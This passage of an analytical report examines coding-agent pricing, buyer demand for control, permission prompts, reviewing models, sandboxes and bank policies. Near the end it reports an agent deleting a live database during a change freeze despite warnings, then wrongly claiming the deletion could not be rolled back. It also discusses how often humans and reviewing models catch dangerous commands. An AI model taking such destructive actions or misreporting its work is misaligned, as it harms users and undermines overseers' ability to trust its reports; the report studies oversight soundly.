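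Subscription prices stayed the same, but many subscribers got less. Under GitHub's old system, someone who ran out of requests could often carry on with a cheaper model. Now they have to buy more credits or stop. CloudZero quotes one reaction: "You will get less, but pay the same price." People with annual plans could keep paying by the request until their plans expired, but GitHub made many models use up more requests.

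Business customers' temporary allowance then ended on September 1, which cut the included credits by 37% on the Business plan and 44% on Enterprise, with no change in price. In October, GitHub also began charging in advance for seats when customers paid by card or PayPal.

GitHub paused several kinds of Copilot sign-up in April to protect the service's reliability, and it was still refusing new individual subscribers when metered pricing began. In September it began reopening sign-up to new business customers who paid by card or PayPal. A vendor that refuses customers at its listed price could probably have charged more, so Copilot's prices in those months don't reliably show the most that buyers would have paid.

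Cursor had moved in the same direction a year earlier. In June 2025 it replaced the 500 fast requests a month on its $20 plan with $20 of model use at the model makers' prices, and introduced a $200 plan for heavy users. Some subscribers ran up unexpected charges, and in July the company apologised and offered refunds.

The model makers changed their terms too. Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* describes how both companies acted in spring 2026 to charge business customers full API prices, the rates for direct access to a model, instead of the steeply discounted prices they had offered before. All these changes concerned the cost of running agents, so they provide little evidence about whether buyers wanted more or less control.

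### A day of suggestions and one long agent session

GitHub's published token rates allow a rough estimate of how much more an agent costs to run. Suppose a developer edits code for four hours a day and the editor sends 2,000 requests for suggestions in that time, about eight a minute. Each request contains 2,000 tokens of code and returns 50. GitHub lists no rate for suggestions, so this example uses GPT-6 Luna, one of the two cheapest models listed, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The input costs $0.40 and the output $0.05, for a total of $0.45 a day.

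Now suppose the developer gives an agent one long task that takes 100 calls to the model. The harness sends the whole conversation with each call, so if the conversation averages 70,000 tokens, the session uses 7 million input tokens. Providers charge much less for cached input, which they have kept from an earlier call. The example assumes that 90% of the input gets this lower rate, that the other 10% costs slightly more than usual because the provider stores it for later calls, and that the model writes 50,000 tokens in total.

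| Model running the agent | Cached input | New input | Output | Total | Compared with a day of suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.06 | $0.09 | $0.03 | $0.18 | 0.4 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.63 | $1.75 | $0.50 | $2.88 | 6 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.26 | $3.50 | $1.00 | $5.76 | 13 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.26 | $7.00 | $2.00 | $10.26 | 23 times |

On the same cheap model, the agent session costs less than the day of suggestions, but only because the example applies caching to the agent and not to the suggestions. With caching, the suggestions would cost about $0.14 a day, slightly less than the agent. The agent in this example is expensive mainly because of the model. The three Claude models cost 20 to 80 times as much as Luna for new input and output.

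The totals depend heavily on how much of the input is cached and how many tokens a task uses. copilot-session-usage's *Pricing Reference*, which documents a tool for calculating costs from an editor's logs, gives an example session with 85% cached input. At that share, the session on Opus 5.5 would cost $7.44. *Supreme Model Picker*, a guide to Copilot's models, estimates that Copilot's heaviest uses take nearly a thousand times as many tokens as its lightest.

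The Indiana Office of Technology's *Copilot AI Credits*, a guide for Copilot users in the state government, also finds that the choice of model affects cost most. It compares a chat exchange of 3,000 tokens with a fairly short agent session of 60,000. The agent session costs about 14 times as much on the same model, but switching from GPT-6 Luna to Claude Fable 5 makes either one about 100 times as expensive. An agent session on Luna costs less than a chat exchange on Claude Sonnet 5.

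With Opus 5.5, the 1,900 credits in a Business plan would pay for three of the long sessions in the table. The promotional allowance would have paid for five. A developer who ran one such session every working day would use about $115 of credits a month, six times the price of the plan.

However, the cost of a given task is falling. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. The session in the table would have cost $8.78 on Opus 5, so Anthropic's lower token rates alone would have cut its cost by 34%. Agents can therefore become cheaper even if buyers value them as much as before.

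### Why suggestions come at no extra charge

GitHub might include suggestions without charge because they are worth little to buyers, because they cost little to supply, or because it gains from selling them together with agents.

Low cost is part of the answer. At $0.45 a day, suggestions would cost $9 over 20 working days, almost the whole price of the $10 plan. GitHub probably spends well below that, because it uses its own specialised models and few developers type for four hours every day, but the cost is unlikely to be negligible.

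More importantly, the cost of providing suggestions has a natural limit. A person can type for only so many hours, so the heaviest user may cost a few times as much as an average one. Someone using agents can start ten sessions at once and leave them running overnight. A flat fee can cover suggestions without much risk to the vendor, but agents can cost the vendor far more than the subscriber pays.

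Buyers may value suggestions highly even when there is no extra charge for them. A developer who wants more than the free plan's 2,000 completions a month has to pay at least $10 a month, even if they never use the credits. Anyone who subscribes only for suggestions must think unlimited suggestions are worth that price. The number of such subscribers would be good evidence of demand for a constrained assistant, but GitHub's price announcements don't include it.

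Selling suggestions and agents together also helps GitHub. Developers who subscribe for suggestions already have credits to spend, which gives them a reason to try Copilot's agent before a rival's. A company that sold only suggestions would have to charge for something Copilot's subscribers get with their plan.

This also leaves few separate prices to study, since none of the products whose histories appear above now sells suggestions alone.

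### What Anthropic's customers spend

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 to prepare for selling shares to the public. *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports the filing's figures on agent spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Claude Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Claude Enterprise users who did use it spent about 20 times as much, or up to roughly $1,500 a month each.

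The article's summary says that business users of Claude Code spend 20 times as much as ordinary users. That much stronger claim doesn't follow from the filing, which compares the average of one group with the top of another. If the top 5% of Claude Code users spent $1,500 a month and the other 95% spent $100, the overall average would be $170, a little over twice the $75 figure.

These figures also don't compare agents with constrained assistants. The group without Claude Code is probably mostly people who don't write software, and they might spend little on AI whatever tool they had. Some of them may also use an agent, Anthropic's Cowork, for office tasks.

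Metered use brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, $13.1 billion out of $16.3 billion. The company also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means customers it already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. That measure excludes individual subscriptions. The increase could come from more employees using Claude, longer tasks or the loss of the discounts that Willison describes, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

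Vendors have a reason to want heavy agent users. One who pays $1,500 a month brings in as much revenue as 150 people who pay $10 a month for suggestions, but also costs far more to serve.

### The controls that businesses get

Metered pricing has given companies a reason to want a limit on their bills, which is one kind of control. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that companies were objecting to the cost of AI, and that a consultant said a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The story is secondhand and the amount is extraordinary, but smaller unexpected bills are easy to imagine on any metered plan without a limit.

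GitHub introduced new budget controls along with metered pricing. According to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for organizations and enterprises*, administrators can set budgets for the enterprise, an organisation, a cost centre or a single user. They can also choose whether Copilot stops or continues at extra cost when the included credits run out. In October, GitHub (2026) extended an organisation's budgets and model policies to agents that run as automated services without a signed-in user. It also let owners suspend an agent's access.

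The same month, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced controls over who could request AI reviews and whose allowance they would count against. Spending limits in general do not require a special business plan, because individual subscribers can also cap what they spend beyond their allowance.

A budget offers little control over what an agent does. It can stop an agent that has used too many tokens, but a command that deletes a database may cost less than a cent.

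GitHub also sells controls that deal more directly with agents' actions. GitHub's *November '25 enterprise roundup* (2025) lists a public preview of AI controls for enterprises. Its *March '26 enterprise roundup* (2026) describes controls that by then included detailed session logs, lists of approved outside tools and delegated administration. CloudZero presents the $19 Business plan as the one for organisations that need policy controls and protection against intellectual property claims.

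These controls mostly serve the people who manage developers. In Indiana, for example, the state's technology office decides which models are available in Copilot, and agencies can't change the list. The office also limits each agency to the credits that come with its own seats. Both rules restrict the people using Copilot as much as they restrict the software.

In their plan descriptions, vendors do not present approval prompts, checkpoints or undo as reasons to pay more, although these are the controls a developer would use most while working with an agent. They may include these controls in every plan because they cost little to provide, or because few people would use an agent without them.

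Keeping control over data sometimes means giving up capability. GitHub (2026) offers Claude Fable 5.2 on its Business and Enterprise plans, but administrators have to turn it on, and by default the model requires data retention. A company that won't accept those terms goes without one of the strongest models and still pays the same for each seat. The number of companies that leave Fable off may partly reflect how much they value control over their data, but many may leave it off because it is expensive or because they never changed the default.

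Buyers may also pay separately for control over where their data goes. GitHub's *Available plans* appears to describe a surcharge for requests that must stay in a particular region or comply with FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. This surcharge is closer to a price for control than anything in the standard plans, but it may only cover the cost of separate servers, and some customers pay it because they have no legal alternative.

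Some combinations of features and controls are not for sale. In August 2026, GitHub announced that it would merge Copilot's chat on its website and mobile app with the cloud agent under a single policy, so a company can no longer keep chat there while blocking the agent. GitHub will also keep chat data for the life of the account instead of 28 days, a change that Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot-Umbau*, tells companies to include in their data deletion plans. Some companies might have paid extra to keep the old arrangement, but price data would not show it. Price data would also miss the Cody customer who offered to pay more for a plan that Sourcegraph was closing.

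### What is left after subtracting the credits

One way to check whether buyers pay more for control is to take the price difference between two Copilot plans and subtract the value of the extra credits in the more expensive one.

| Plans compared | Difference in price | Value of extra credits | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and Pro, as announced | $9 | $9 | $0 |
| Business and Pro, if Pro includes 1,500 credits | $9 | $4 | $5 |
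| Enterprise and Business, standard credits | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| Enterprise and Business, promotional credits | $20 | $40 | –$20 |

At most $5 a month remains, and buyers could be paying it for control or for other benefits. Business customers also get protection against intellectual property claims, pooled credits and access to models that Pro subscribers can't use, including Fable 5.2.

The last row shows how unreliable the method is. During the summer promotion, the remainder for the Enterprise plan was negative, which would mean that customers had to be paid $20 a month to accept its extra features. Much more likely, GitHub was generous with credits to make the pricing change easier to accept.

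The subtraction also assumes that every credit is worth a cent to the buyer. A company whose developers each use 1,000 credits a month gains nothing from the extra 2,000 in the Enterprise plan. If it buys that plan anyway, it must want something else, perhaps the earlier access to new models. A company with heavy users might buy the same plan for its credits and have no interest in the other features. Both pay $39 per user, so the price can't show why each company bought the plan.

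Vendors also have a reason to reserve administrative controls for business plans, even if those controls cost nothing to supply. Individuals have little use for delegated administrators or an approved list of models, but a large company may consider them essential, so a vendor can use them to charge companies more than individuals. Part of the extra price would then depend on what companies can afford.

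### An experiment that could measure the premium

A choice experiment could separate the effect of control from that of a plan's other features. Researchers would show each buyer a series of paired plans and ask which they would buy. They would randomly vary price, included use, the agent's success rate on a standard set of tasks, and controls, each independently of the others, to estimate how much each feature affected buyers' choices.

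Suppose two plans are identical except that one adds command logs, folder limits and more reliable undo. The results might look like this:

| Extra monthly price for more control | Buyers who choose it |
|---|---|
| $0 | 70% |
| $5 | 60% |
| $10 | 50% |
| $15 | 40% |
| $20 | 30% |

The typical buyer's control premium would be $10, the extra price at which half of buyers choose each plan. Researchers usually estimate this premium with a logit model, in which the logarithm of the odds of choosing the more expensive plan equals *a* − *b* × the extra price. Here *a* is about 0.85 and *b* is about 0.085 per dollar, so the premium, *a* / *b*, is $10. If each buyer made one choice, a study would need about 390 buyers at each price to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 60%.

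An average premium could hide large differences between buyers. If one company in five would pay an extra $50 a month for more control and the rest would pay nothing extra, the average premium would be $10. A vendor that raised everyone's price by $10 to fund the controls would annoy the four in five customers who wouldn't pay for them. It would do better to sell the controls separately for close to $50.

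The experiment should test each control separately. An approval prompt slows the developer down, while a log does not, so a package containing both could appear worthless even if buyers would pay for the log. Developers and the managers who approve purchases should take part separately, because they may want different things. Participants should also try the tools first, including on a task where the agent makes a damaging mistake, because someone who has never needed to reverse an agent's work may not know what undo is worth.

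The students in the trial by Chen and colleagues who said they would rather keep Copilot did not have to pay for that preference. An experiment could offer people like them a constrained assistant and an agent at different prices, to test whether they would still choose the assistant if it cost $5 more than the agent, or only if it cost less.

People often overstate what they would pay. The researchers could reduce this problem by giving each participant a real budget, picking one of their choices at random and making them buy that plan at the stated price. A vendor could get even better evidence by offering new customers the same plan with an optional set of controls, at a price that varied randomly between customers. It would then have purchase records, and could see a year later how many customers renewed.

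## How much control users keep when they work with agents

Prices are weak evidence of how much control buyers want, but we can also look at how people set up and supervise their agents. Developers who choose agents have not generally given up control over them. Most report restricting what their agents can do, but they also approve nearly every request for permission, and heavy users often turn the requests off. During 2026, Claude Code and Cursor began sending most of these requests to a second AI model by default instead of to the user.

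### Ways to restrict an agent

Before an agent starts on the signup form, the developer can ask for a plan and correct it before any file changes. The developer can also choose which commands need no approval. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes these options for Copilot in Visual Studio Code. When the agent needs to build the project, the developer can approve the command once, for the session or permanently, and can approve either that exact command or every command that begins the same way. These choices gradually form an allowlist, a list of commands that run without an approval prompt. Allowing every Python command, rather than only the project's tests, gives up nearly all control over what the agent does, because a Python script can delete files or send data over the internet.

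Two other settings limit the damage an unsupervised agent can do. A sandbox restricts which files and internet addresses the agent's commands can reach. Under the defaults in Cursor's *Run Modes*, sandboxed commands can change files inside the project but hardly anywhere else, and can contact only a list of common software sites. They can still read files elsewhere on the computer unless the user changes a separate setting that Cursor added in October 2026.

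A worktree is a separate copy of the project's files for the agent to work in. The developer's unfinished edits stay untouched, and a failed attempt is easy to discard. A worktree doesn't by itself stop a command from affecting the rest of the computer, but Copilot's worktree sessions in Visual Studio Code always run without approval prompts.

While the agent works, the developer can interrupt it or answer its prompts. With Copilot's default approvals, the agent stopped nine times in one Visual Studio Magazine (2026) test and 13 times in another. Auto-run removes those stops and leaves the developer to review the finished changes, often as a pull request. Companies can prevent their developers from skipping prompts in Visual Studio Code and Copilot's command-line tool, using a setting announced in GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026).

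### What developers report

In Stack Overflow's April 2026 poll, 60% of respondents said they block agents from making unapproved changes to systems, and 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. These figures are self-reported, and the wording is open to interpretation. For example, a developer who lets an agent work alone for an hour and then reads every changed line could reasonably say that it had not run entirely on autopilot.

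The averages may also hide large differences between people. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that the autonomy they granted varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. The team recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, so the sample doesn't represent developers in general. Still, the result suggests that some people closely control agents for almost all their work and others for almost none of it.

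### What the logs show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found in Claude Code records that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

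Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with beginners approving each action and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. The figures on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been comfortable with automatic approval from the start.

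More interruptions don't necessarily mean closer supervision. Users who answer approval prompts can redirect the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt. Users corrected the agent or supplied missing technical context in only 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If those shares also hold for experienced users, they corrected the agent in about 3% of turns.

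The median turn, or stretch of uninterrupted work, lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as many new users arrived. Anthropic reports these durations by date rather than by how experienced the user was, so they don't show whether people allow longer runs as they gain practice.

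By June 2026, many users had loosened their permission settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point done that or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Between half and nearly all of them, depending on how one reads Anthropic's figures, had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command.

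These records don't contradict the Stack Overflow poll. A quarter of sessions can come from far fewer than a quarter of users, and someone who has switched off the checks once may rarely do so. But the poll probably overstates how much protection developers with a broad Python rule get from their settings. Such a developer could truthfully report blocking unapproved changes, because the agent still asks about other things.

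### Several agents at once

Approving each step gets harder when a developer runs several agents. If each task stops for approval about ten times, as in Visual Studio Magazine's tests, three agents produce about 30 prompts, and for each one the developer has to remember what that agent is supposed to be doing.

In Stack Overflow's poll, 69% used a single agent, 17% used several specialised ones and 16% used several that overlapped or worked together. Daily use was higher among people with several specialised agents (85%) or several overlapping or coordinated ones (77%) than among those with one (54%).

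Cursor's logs show a similar divide. Hollick's *The asymmetry of token consumption* reports that 40.4% of the most engaged users started a chat with at least two other agents running, compared with 3.1% of users between the median and the top tenth. Heavy users also run subagents far more often, as Cursor's figures above show. A subagent takes its instructions from another agent, so the user may never read them.

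Cursor's cloud agents never ask the user to approve an action, according to the company's current documentation. Truell reports that these agents created 35% of Cursor's own merged pull requests in early 2026. If they already worked this way then, nobody approved any individual step in that work, and the company's developers could control it only through the instructions they gave, the access they allowed and the review at the end.

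### How the default settings changed

In early 2025, Copilot's new agent mode needed the user's permission to run terminal commands, according to GitHub (2025). Cursor's older default also required approval for terminal commands but let the agent change most project files freely. Claude Code was stricter and required approval for file changes as well.

| Product | Earlier default | Default in late 2026 |
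|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before commands and file changes | On most plans, a second model reviews actions in place of the user |
| Cursor's agent on the user's own machine | Edit project files freely, ask before terminal commands | Use the allowlist and sandbox where possible, and a second model for the rest |
| Copilot in Visual Studio Code | Ask before terminal commands | Ask, except for common read-only commands and anything the user has allowed |

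Anthropic phased in Claude Code's auto mode, introducing it as an option in March 2026 and extending it to the cheaper Pro plan in May, as its *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) records. On August 14 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for people who had already set a different default. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

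Cursor moved faster. On May 22, 2026, it stopped offering new users its "Ask Every Time" mode, though they can get the same effect by leaving the allowlist empty. A week later, it made Auto-review, its own reviewing model, the recommended default.

Cursor also pushed existing users toward Auto-review. When the agent asked to run a command, the approval prompt included a pre-ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review". Anyone who approved the command without unticking the box changed the setting for all later work. Paul_Boudreaux reported this as a bug on Cursor's forum in *Run mode not respected*. A staff member replied that the box was "an intentional nudge" but conceded that it wasn't clear enough about consent. In another thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user described restoring the allowlist setting at least ten times. Staff said Auto-review was safer for most allowlist users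 because they clicked Run on every command.

Both people who filed these reports wanted tighter control, and both answered "No" on the form when asked whether the problem stopped them from using Cursor. Two complaints are too few to show what most customers would do, but they illustrate that a buyer can care about control and still stay with a product that weakens it.

Copilot offers an option in which a model judges each action, and others that skip approval entirely, but its documentation still lists manual permissions as the default in late 2026. Techzine reported in June that Visual Studio Code had enabled Autopilot by default for everyone, which seems to mean that users could now choose it without first turning on a preview setting. OpenAI's Codex also keeps automatic review optional, and by default asks the user when it needs to go beyond its sandbox.

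All these products now offer a wider range of permissions, but only some vendors have changed the default. Anthropic's change makes later usage data harder to interpret. Before August 2026, Claude Code users who worked without permission prompts had usually chosen to, but many who have done so since may never have opened the settings.

### What replaced the prompts

The replacement is usually a sandbox, a reviewing model or both. Cursor runs commands on the allowlist and tries to run other shell commands in the sandbox. Only commands that need more access go to the reviewing model, which can read the relevant files before comparing the action with the user's request. If the model blocks an action, it returns an explanation and the agent looks for another way. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and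 that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

In an example from OpenAI, automatic review reduced the number of decisions left to the user from 720 to three. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes 10,000 actions by Codex, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have produced approval prompts in manual mode. A reviewing model approved 713 of them and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

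Claude Code's auto mode is designed to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval.

A sandbox applies the same limits every time, so a user can know in advance what a command can't reach, whereas a reviewing model can judge whether an action suits the task but can also be wrong. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes widely about AI tools, said in response to the launch of auto mode that he still wanted a sandbox with fixed limits by default and trusted it far more than a reviewing model. The definition of controllability used here supports his view, because it includes being able to foresee what a tool might do.

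### How much approval prompts catch

If a user accepts every permission prompt, the agent does the same things it would do under auto-run, only more slowly. Claude Code users come close to this, approving 97% of prompts according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a careful reviewer should approve about 97% of them. OpenAI's reviewing model approves around 99% of the actions it sees, and that rate alone is not evidence that it reviews them poorly. To tell careful approval from habit, we need to know how people respond to dangerous requests.

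Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it followed 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

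Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. Requiring a human's approval as well as the model's would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Someone whose own customer database was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its new default was safer than the old one. Even so, the testers caught only one dangerous command in seven, and people would have to do several times better on their own projects for prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

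Wu and colleagues found signs of the same habit in developers' accounts of their real work. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, possibly because heavy users hear about more incidents and face more prompts.

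Part of the problem is that approval prompts show the command but not its effect on the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) makes this point. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, so a developer could read the whole prompt and still have no basis for a decision. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They recommend making it clearer whether actions can be reversed. They also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool should not treat it as a lasting preference.

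Users are much more selective when an agent asks about the direction of the work. In Claude Code, they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, 13 times the rate for individual actions. Some of these rejections may only be requests for small changes. But a plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms developers can judge, before it spends time on the wrong work.

### Moving control to the start and end of a task

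The high rejection rate for plans supports the argument that users are changing where they exercise control, not losing it. Truell describes the developer's role as defining the problem and setting the criteria for review. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, and that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety. Wu and colleagues found that developers intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. A good plan and a careful final review should catch these mistakes.

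Final review, however, covers the code an agent produced, but not everything the agent did along the way. If an agent working on the signup form reads a secret key and sends it to an outside service, the finished pull request may show no sign of it. Control therefore also depends on limits that someone set before the agent started, such as a sandbox or an account with few permissions.

Those limits can fail too. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. Writing a good rule means anticipating what an agent might do, which may be harder than recognising a bad action when it appears.

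The final review also has to happen. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 merged pull requests by agents in larger public projects in May and June 2026, and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor, but these differences are uncertain because there were so few pull requests per product. The developer who ran the agent may also have read the code before submitting it, which GitHub wouldn't record as a review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell as output grew.

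Developers seem to want better controls of a different kind. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Limits on access, readable logs and reliable undo would directly help meet these requests, whereas more frequent prompts would do little for any of them.

An experiment could test whether users' control has shrunk or has moved from approving each action to approving plans, reviewing results and relying on a sandbox. Researchers would randomly assign developers to approve each action, to approve a plan and review the result, or to do all of these. Each agent's work would contain three planted problems: a misreading of the request, a harmful command that leaves no trace in the code, and a bug in the finished program. If control has moved, developers who approve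 a plan and review the result should catch at least as many misreadings and bugs as those who approve each action, and the sandbox should stop the harmful command. If they catch fewer, losing the approval prompts has reduced their control. Participants should work on their own projects so that they have a reason to care about the outcome, and researchers should restore each project from a copy afterwards.

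Anthropic could run a weaker version of this test with data it already has, because it changed the default for Pro, Max and Team users in August 2026 while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. If supervision moved elsewhere, Pro, Max and Team users should have started to reject more of the agent's plans, interrupt it more often or revise more of its finished work, compared with Enterprise users over the same weeks. If none of these increased, most of the Pro, Max and Team users probably stopped checking.

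## Buyers for whom an agent's mistake is expensive

If constrained assistants have a lasting market, it should be among the buyers who lose most when an agent makes a mistake. A bank or a hospital might accept slower work from a tool that can't touch its live systems. If so, these buyers would use agents less than others do, allow code suggestions but forbid agents, or go back to suggestions after an agent caused damage. The best evidence is from banks, and it shows little sign of this. Banks are buying agents, then limiting who can use them and what the agents can reach.

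### Agent use by industry

In Stack Overflow's April 2026 poll, 55% of respondents in fintech used agents daily, compared with 44% in software development, 36% in healthcare, 35% in government, 31% in banking and 17% in energy. The figure for all respondents was 37%, so healthcare and government were about average. Banking matched retail, where a faulty change usually costs less. Of the industries where mistakes are expensive, only energy clearly fits the prediction.

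Stack Overflow doesn't give the size of each group, but the groups must be small. About 1,100 respondents across 13 industries average at most 85 per industry, so a typical figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The groups probably aren't equal either. If half the respondents worked in software development, the other 12 industries would average 46 people each, and the 13-point gap between software and banking could be chance. Energy's 17% could be two people out of twelve.

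Fintech companies had the highest figure of all, even though they make software for payments, lending and trading, where a bad change can send money to the wrong account. Stack Overflow links this to prediction markets, cryptocurrency and sports betting, whose apps depend on real-time data that agents help to supply. These companies may lose more from a mistake but also gain more from building quickly. The simple prediction that they would be among the most cautious buyers is based only on the losses.

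The poll is also a rough test because it asked about agents for any kind of work, not only programming, and its industry breakdown covers only daily agent use. A bank employee who doesn't use agents every day might use them weekly, rely on suggestions or use no AI at all.

### What banks restrict

Many of the restrictions at banks concern where data goes, not what a tool may do. If a bank's objection to an agent would disappear once the agent ran on the bank's own servers, the bank is not asking for a constrained assistant. A suggestion tool that sends code to an outside model would raise the same objection.

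Goldman Sachs removed its Hong Kong bankers' access to Claude after taking a strict view of its contract with Anthropic, according to The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says*. The bank concluded that staff there should not use any Anthropic product, whether a chat window or an agent. *Claude Code Capped at $2,000 Monthly by JPMorgan* (Blake, 2026) reports that Wells Fargo, Citi and Bank of America have restricted ChatGPT and similar tools because of worries about compliance and data security. Yet Citi also chose Claude for its developers, partly for its "advanced planning and agentic coding capabilities", according to a customer quotation in Anthropic's *Claude Code for Enterprise*. The page is advertising, but it shows that a bank can be strict about data and still want an agent.

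Other rules limit who may use the tools. PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reports that Goldman first encouraged bankers and traders to build their own applications, then restricted Claude Code and GitHub's coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists. Goldman cited productivity and risk management. Those who kept access are presumably best able to check an agent's work. The rule covers GitHub's tools as well as Claude Code, so it doesn't move users from agents to tools that only suggest code.

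The same article describes three other banks' approaches. BNY runs more than 400 AI-enabled solutions through a governed internal platform, MUFG built its own alternative to Claude Code, and Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds them responsible for the code they commit. "Coding assistants" could mean suggestions, agents or both, so Deutsche Bank might fit the prediction.

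JPMorgan comes closest to limiting what the tool itself may do. Blake reports that developers in earlier pilots ran Claude directly from their desktops. The bank's new system, Devspace, runs agents in isolated containers on Amazon's cloud, grants permissions for each task and logs activity. The agents no longer have standing access to employees' credentials and internal systems. They are still agents, however, and Blake reports that JPMorgan plans to let them work for hours, then days, then weeks.

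This is a secondhand account from a small site, but the bank's own statements are consistent with it. According to JPMorganChase (2026), its technology strategy team has told staff that autonomy and controls "must grow in tandem". Quartz (2026) quotes the bank's Waldron comparing the new agents to team managers, who can divide up a problem and delegate the parts.

JPMorgan also capped some engineers' use of Claude Code at $2,000 a month, with increases on request. The cap limits spending but does not prevent harmful commands. It is about 105 times the price of a Copilot Business seat, which includes unlimited suggestions, so a bank that wanted only suggestions would have no reason to set the cap that high.

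Business Quarter's *Barclays pushes Claude deeper into banking operations* (2026) reports that Barclays expects half its developers to have Claude Code by the end of 2026, and a majority of its software engineers to have it in 2027. These are plans, and the other half may be using tools that only suggest code in the meantime. Still, Barclays would not be planning to give agents to most of its engineers if it considered them too dangerous for its code.

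Banks may not be a good guide to other cautious buyers. Much of what a coding agent can damage at a bank is data, which the bank can often restore from a copy, but a fault in the software of an infusion pump or an aircraft can injure someone before anyone notices it. Hospitals, defence bodies and makers of safety-critical software may therefore choose differently. Indiana's state technology office limits models and spending, as described earlier. It evidently still expects agencies to run agent sessions, because its staff guide includes their cost.

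### Three incidents on live systems

When an agent damages a live system, the system's owner has a good reason to switch to a tool that can't act. In three well-documented cases of such damage, the companies involved changed what agents could reach, how easily someone could undo a deletion, or who had to review a change.

Replit builds and hosts applications from written requests. In July 2025, its agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the agent deleted it during a freeze on all changes. According to SaaStr, the agent ignored instructions that included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data himself. heise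 online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that it was a demo application, though Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work.

Replit had been using one database for previews, testing and the live application. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the company would separate development and live databases automatically, improve recovery and add a planning-only mode. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database, although it can usually read a copy. Users must approve changes to the database's structure before they take effect. Customers can also restore live data to a point up to seven days earlier on the Core plan and up to 28 days earlier on the Pro and Teams plans.

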